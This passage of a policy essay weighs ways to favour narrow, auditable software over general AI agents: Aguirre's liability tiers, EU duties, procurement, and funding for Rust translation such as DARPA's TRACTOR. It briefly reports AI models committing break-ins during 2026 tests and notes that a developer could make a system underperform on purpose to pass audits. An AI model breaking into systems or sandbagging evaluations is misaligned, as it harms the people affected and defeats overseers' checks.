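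The EU's AI Act also has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. They clearly apply to a laboratory that sells access to its model, and they probably apply to one that sells only the programs its model writes. The second laboratory might argue that it never put the model on the market, but the preamble limits the exception for internal use to processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others, and a builder model is essential to the programs it writes. The duties should apply in this case because keeping the model inside the laboratory doesn't prevent break-ins like those during the tests of 2026.

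## Liability tiers, procurement and public funding as ways to favor narrow software

Existing law gives a bank only small and uncertain savings for choosing a program over an agent. Governments could strengthen the incentive by making general agents riskier to sell, buying audited programs themselves, or paying people to write them.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes liability tiers in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI that could broadly replace people. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little supervision, or could easily be made to. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. A system has strong generality if it does many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't trained for. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold,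 which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best, as AlphaFold does but GPT-4 does not.

In the appendixes, Aguirre turns these properties into five tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly a safety case |
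| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Stricter safety case, permanent off-switch and other controls |
| RT-4 | Over 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed limit. The prohibition in the last row would hold until countries agreed to lift it.

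Liability follows the same division. A company that creates or runs a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would have to pay for any harm the system caused even if it had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the system could have to pay, and they would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

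A developer could avoid these rules by qualifying for a *safe harbor*, where only the usual liability for carelessness applies. It would have to show that its system is narrow, weak, passive (barely able to act without a person), small in computing terms, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. An agency, or an auditor it approved, would judge the claim. Aguirre thinks, though, that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

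### Placing a scheduling program and an office agent

Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines may not belong in any tier. In an earlier chapter, Aguirre defines an ordinary program as a list of instructions and an AI system as one that learns from data. The finished rule is four terms of arithmetic and does not learn from data. But AlphaEvolve found it by testing candidates on past workloads, so an official could argue that it counts as AI, and could make a similar argument under EU law.

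If Google's one-line rule for picking a machine does count, it faces harsh requirements under the tiers. The rule is narrow, but it makes decisions without human approval, as a trading bot does, and it outperformed the rule Google's engineers had been using. That arguably makes it strong in both autonomy and intelligence, which would put it in RT-2 and require Google to register it and commission independent audits. A lenient official might decide that picking a machine is not a complex action and put the rule in RT-1. The liability rules suit it better, because being narrow is enough to qualify for a safe harbor.

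A general office agent that reads email, drafts contracts and pays bills would be in RT-3 and face strict liability if it were built on a current leading model. It is autonomous and general, and Aguirre already counted OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, as strong in intelligence. He would treat a capable but limited personal assistant more leniently because it is weak in intelligence, but fewer assistants will qualify as models improve.

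The builder model, which writes and tests software for days, is also autonomous, general and intelligent, so it would be in RT-3 alongside the office agent. Aguirre's strict liability covers harm done by a model's outputs as well as its actions, and a program is an output. So a laboratory could face strict liability for a claims program that would qualify as narrow if people had written it.

Legislators who wanted to favor narrow, auditable programs could end a laboratory's strict liability for a program its model wrote once an independent auditor approves it, but the laboratory would then have less reason to make sure the model hides no flaws. Limiting the exemption to proven properties might be a reasonable compromise, because the laboratory would still be liable for flaws outside the proof.

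### When liability changes a decision

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year more from an office agent than it would from a set of narrow programs. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, and the programs have none. The expected payment is

chance of harm × chance that victims can trace it × the smaller of the damage and what the company can pay.

If victims can always trace the harm and the company can pay in full, its expected payment is $20 million a year, so it should switch to the programs. If victims can trace the harm only 40% of the time, the expected payment falls to $8 million and the company does better by keeping the agent. If victims can always trace the harm but the company goes bankrupt after paying $500 million, the expected payment is $5 million and the company still does better by keeping the agent.

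Strict liability helps with only part of this. Victims no longer have to prove carelessness, so a company gains less from selling a system in which nobody can find an incriminating line. But victims still have to show that the agent caused the harm. Anthropic took until August 2026 to find a break-in that its model had committed in January, and outsiders usually have much less evidence.

Joint and several liability makes compensation more likely, because if a software company goes bankrupt, the people it harmed could turn to the laboratory that supplied its model. Compulsory insurance would also help if insurers were willing to sell it. Aguirre proposes personal liability because companies can treat a fine as a minor expense. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter with his main proposal, he also wants judges to be able to halt clearly dangerous work before anyone is hurt, which would avoid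 the need to collect damages afterwards.

Liability doesn't work well for the largest disasters, because a company that can pay at most $500 million loses the same amount whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks and wants regulators to take over. He proposes liability first because legislators could clarify it quickly, while the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. Liability is probably most useful for moderate harms that leave clear evidence, such as an agent paying thousands of false invoices.

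### What a public purchaser can require

A government buying software can put a requirement in the contract and reject bids that don't meet it, without waiting for harm or proving who caused it. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal buying, favor memory-safe software, such as programs written in Rust.

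Suppliers could meet a requirement like this fairly soon. Dan Wallach, who manages DARPA's program for translating old code into Rust, reports in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026) that several companies already sell versions of Rust approved under a car safety standard, and that approvals for aircraft, railways and spacecraft are planned.

But memory-safe software isn't necessarily narrow, as the Rust version of Bun shows. A supplier could meet the requirement by writing all the software around an office agent in Rust, even if the model inside is unreadable. To favor narrow software, the contract would have to name a task. For instance, a benefits agency could ask for a program that calculates payments without calling a model, along with a proof that no payment exceeds the legal maximum. The agency's staff would have to write that specification or pay someone who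 could, and fewer companies would be able to bid.

One adopter's decision can spread a program widely. Donors paid for a memory-safe version of sudo, the Linux command that gives a user administrator powers. According to ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026), this version became the default in the Ubuntu operating system in late 2025 and now protects millions of users. Most of them presumably never chose it. A large public purchaser could have a similar effect if suppliers found it cheaper to sell everyone the version they made for the government.

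### Public money for shared code

Much of the software that needs securing has no buyer. Thousands of companies rely on free libraries maintained by a few volunteers. Each company would benefit from a safer version but would get it for free if another company paid. IFP gives this as the reason for public funding.

The Great Refactor would translate 100 million lines of such code into Rust before 2030. A temporary nonprofit with tens of people would choose the libraries, translate them with AI, check the results and persuade maintainers to adopt them. IFP estimates the cost at about $100 million over five years. It wants $50–75 million from the federal government and suggests that industry provide 30–40% of the total.

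IFP's figure works out to $1 a line. Wallach mentions an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. IFP's figure would have looked implausibly low a few years ago, but Bun's translation used only 31 cents' worth of AI per line. Speed isn't an obstacle either. A team starting in August 2026 would have to translate about 80,000 lines a day to finish by the end of 2029, and the Bun agents averaged nearly 49,000.

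Checking would take up much more of the budget. Reading 100 million lines once at 200 lines an hour would take 500,000 hours, but thirty engineers working 2,000 hours a year for five years would have only 300,000 hours for all their work. IFP therefore relies on automated testing, with experts as a final check, and admits that existing tests may not be enough to show that a translation behaves like the original.

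IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion. It assumes that vulnerabilities cost $3,000 each to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of them at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that 70% involve memory. The average memory flaw then costs $27,000, so saving $2 billion would require roughly 74,000 memory flaws, or about one in every 1,350 lines. That rate may be right for neglected code but is probably too high for libraries that people have already examined closely. With a tenth as many flaws, the saving would still be twice the budget.

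At the end of July 2026, IFP was still appealing for people to build the projects in its collection, so The Great Refactor doesn't appear to have started.

### TRACTOR

DARPA's *TRACTOR* program (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate the translation of C, the language of much older software, into Rust of the quality a skilled programmer would write. DARPA announced the program in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. DARPA gives no total budget on the program's page, but one team, led from four universities, received $5 million, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). If the other five received similar amounts, the total would be about $30 million.

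Intel runs all or part of one of the six teams, and its results are among the most detailed. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026), Arvinte and Cornelius describe a tool that translates a program one function or data structure at a time. Ordinary software controls what gets translated next, what the AI model sees and where its answer goes, and the model can't run anything. A model used this way has far fewer opportunities to do harm than the agents in the 2026 incidents, although a separate AI agent in an isolated environment writes some of the tests.

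The tool worked well on DARPA's 80 test projects, which have 150 to 3,000 lines each. With tests to guide the translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 75 projects into versions that passed every test, and GPT-5.4 translated 70.

Arvinte and Cornelius translated a larger program, a command-line version of the code-tracking tool Git with about 112,000 lines, without using its test suite. The translation cost roughly $2,500, or about two cents a line. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately, because the code checked whether two items were stored in the same place instead of whether they had the same contents. Other functions were empty stand-ins. An AI agent guided by a developer repaired these faults, which cost about $6.50 and took eight hours of the developer's time. The command then gave exactly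 the right output on one large set of files.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) made similar progress outside Intel. They translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. Each translation needed 1 to 11 brief human interventions, and all six passed the tests supplied with the originals.

Wallach thinks it is harder to get evidence that a translated program is equivalent to the original than to translate it. Old code often has few tests, and it may be the only record of what the program should do. In one of his examples, a C program greets the user by name but misbehaves if it isn't given a name. A translator could reproduce the fault or print an empty name instead. Most people would prefer the second version, but it isn't equivalent to the original, so someone has to decide which differences count as repairs.

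These projects support the wider strategy mainly by making software easier to check. Companies that want narrow programs could use their tools, and IFP sees Rust as a step toward formal proofs. But the projects don't give an office a reason to replace its general agent. Aguirre asks for more in *Engineering the future*, including a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure forms as part of an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems. Even that effort would mainly reduce the number of vulnerable systems that agents could attack.

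### Getting around the rules

A company could avoid Aguirre's highest tier by connecting many narrow systems that together do what a general agent does. Aguirre recommends such combinations, provided people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. He thinks limits on computing would make these combinations more practical by restricting the single large models they compete with.

The danger of a system built from narrow programs depends mostly on what connects them. If a fixed program sends each claim through reading, pricing and payment, the system can still only process claims, but if a language model chooses which of a thousand programs to run next, the system is a general agent with good tools. Regulators should therefore classify the whole system, including whatever chooses the next step. They can't do this by counting computation. Aguirre's method adds up the computation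 behind every AI output, including the training of other models that contributed. For a chain of AI-written programs, the total would be huge or tiny depending on whether it included training the AI that wrote them, and neither total would measure what the chain can do.

A company might also sell a general agent as an "invoice assistant" to claim that it is narrow. Aguirre's definition requires a fixed and limited set of tasks that developers designed and trained the system for, so an auditor can test the claim by asking the assistant to plan a holiday. A claim that a system is weak is harder to check, because the developer could make the system do badly on purpose during the test. A passive model may need only a short loop of ordinary code to become an agent, so Aguirre would judge it by what it could do after modest changes. Delivered programs are easier to check, because an auditor can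 read what they do and confirm that they have no network access. But an auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be unwilling to reject its claims.

Safety cases and audits also cost a small company a larger share of its income. A laboratory with a hundred products can employ a permanent team to write them, while a start-up may have to pay outsiders. The safe harbor for small models reduces this burden, because developers would only have to supply credible estimates of how much computing they use. Publicly funded proof tools and audited components would help too. Strict liability favors small companies instead, because a company with few assets can take a large risk and go bankrupt if it turns out badly. A rich company might use a small one to take such risks, so there is good reason to make them jointly liable.

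### Rules in one country

A country that acts alone may drive developers elsewhere. Aguirre concedes that developers can generally avoid a local ban on developing a technology easily by moving, so his limits on computing depend on an agreement that includes the United States and China. ARIA came to doubt that countries would reach a consensus on gatekeepers in time.

Liability for selling or running an agent is somewhat harder to escape. A developer that moves abroad but still sells to local customers can be sued in local courts, which can enforce a judgment against any property it has in the country. If it has none, the judgment may be worth very little. Aguirre thinks the EU is weak at enforcing this sort of AI regulation against American companies. Local companies could also lose business to foreign rivals that use agents freely, at least where agents do the work better.

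The objection is much weaker against procurement and public funding. A company has no reason to leave a country because its government buys verified software or pays to repair free libraries. Foreign competitors would also benefit from the repaired code, but that doesn't make it less useful at home. These measures are therefore the easiest for one country to adopt on its own, but they put the least pressure on companies that prefer agents.

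### What the calls for pacing ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI itself works on building better AI (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, they want the ability to slow development if necessary, but are not calling for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that a lab would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone.

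The signatories don't ask for a shift toward narrow software. In an essay from the year before, Aguirre asks for both limits on the most powerful systems and a large industry of controllable tools in their place.

Pacing could still help narrow programs indirectly. In the insurance example, a rapid fall in the price of agent work cut the program's useful life from four years to two. If agents improved more slowly, companies could expect a program to stay worthwhile for longer, and auditors would have more time to check it. The effect would depend on what governments restricted. A limit on AI research by AI would still let today's builder models write claims programs, but a limit on all powerful models could hold back the builders as much as the agents.
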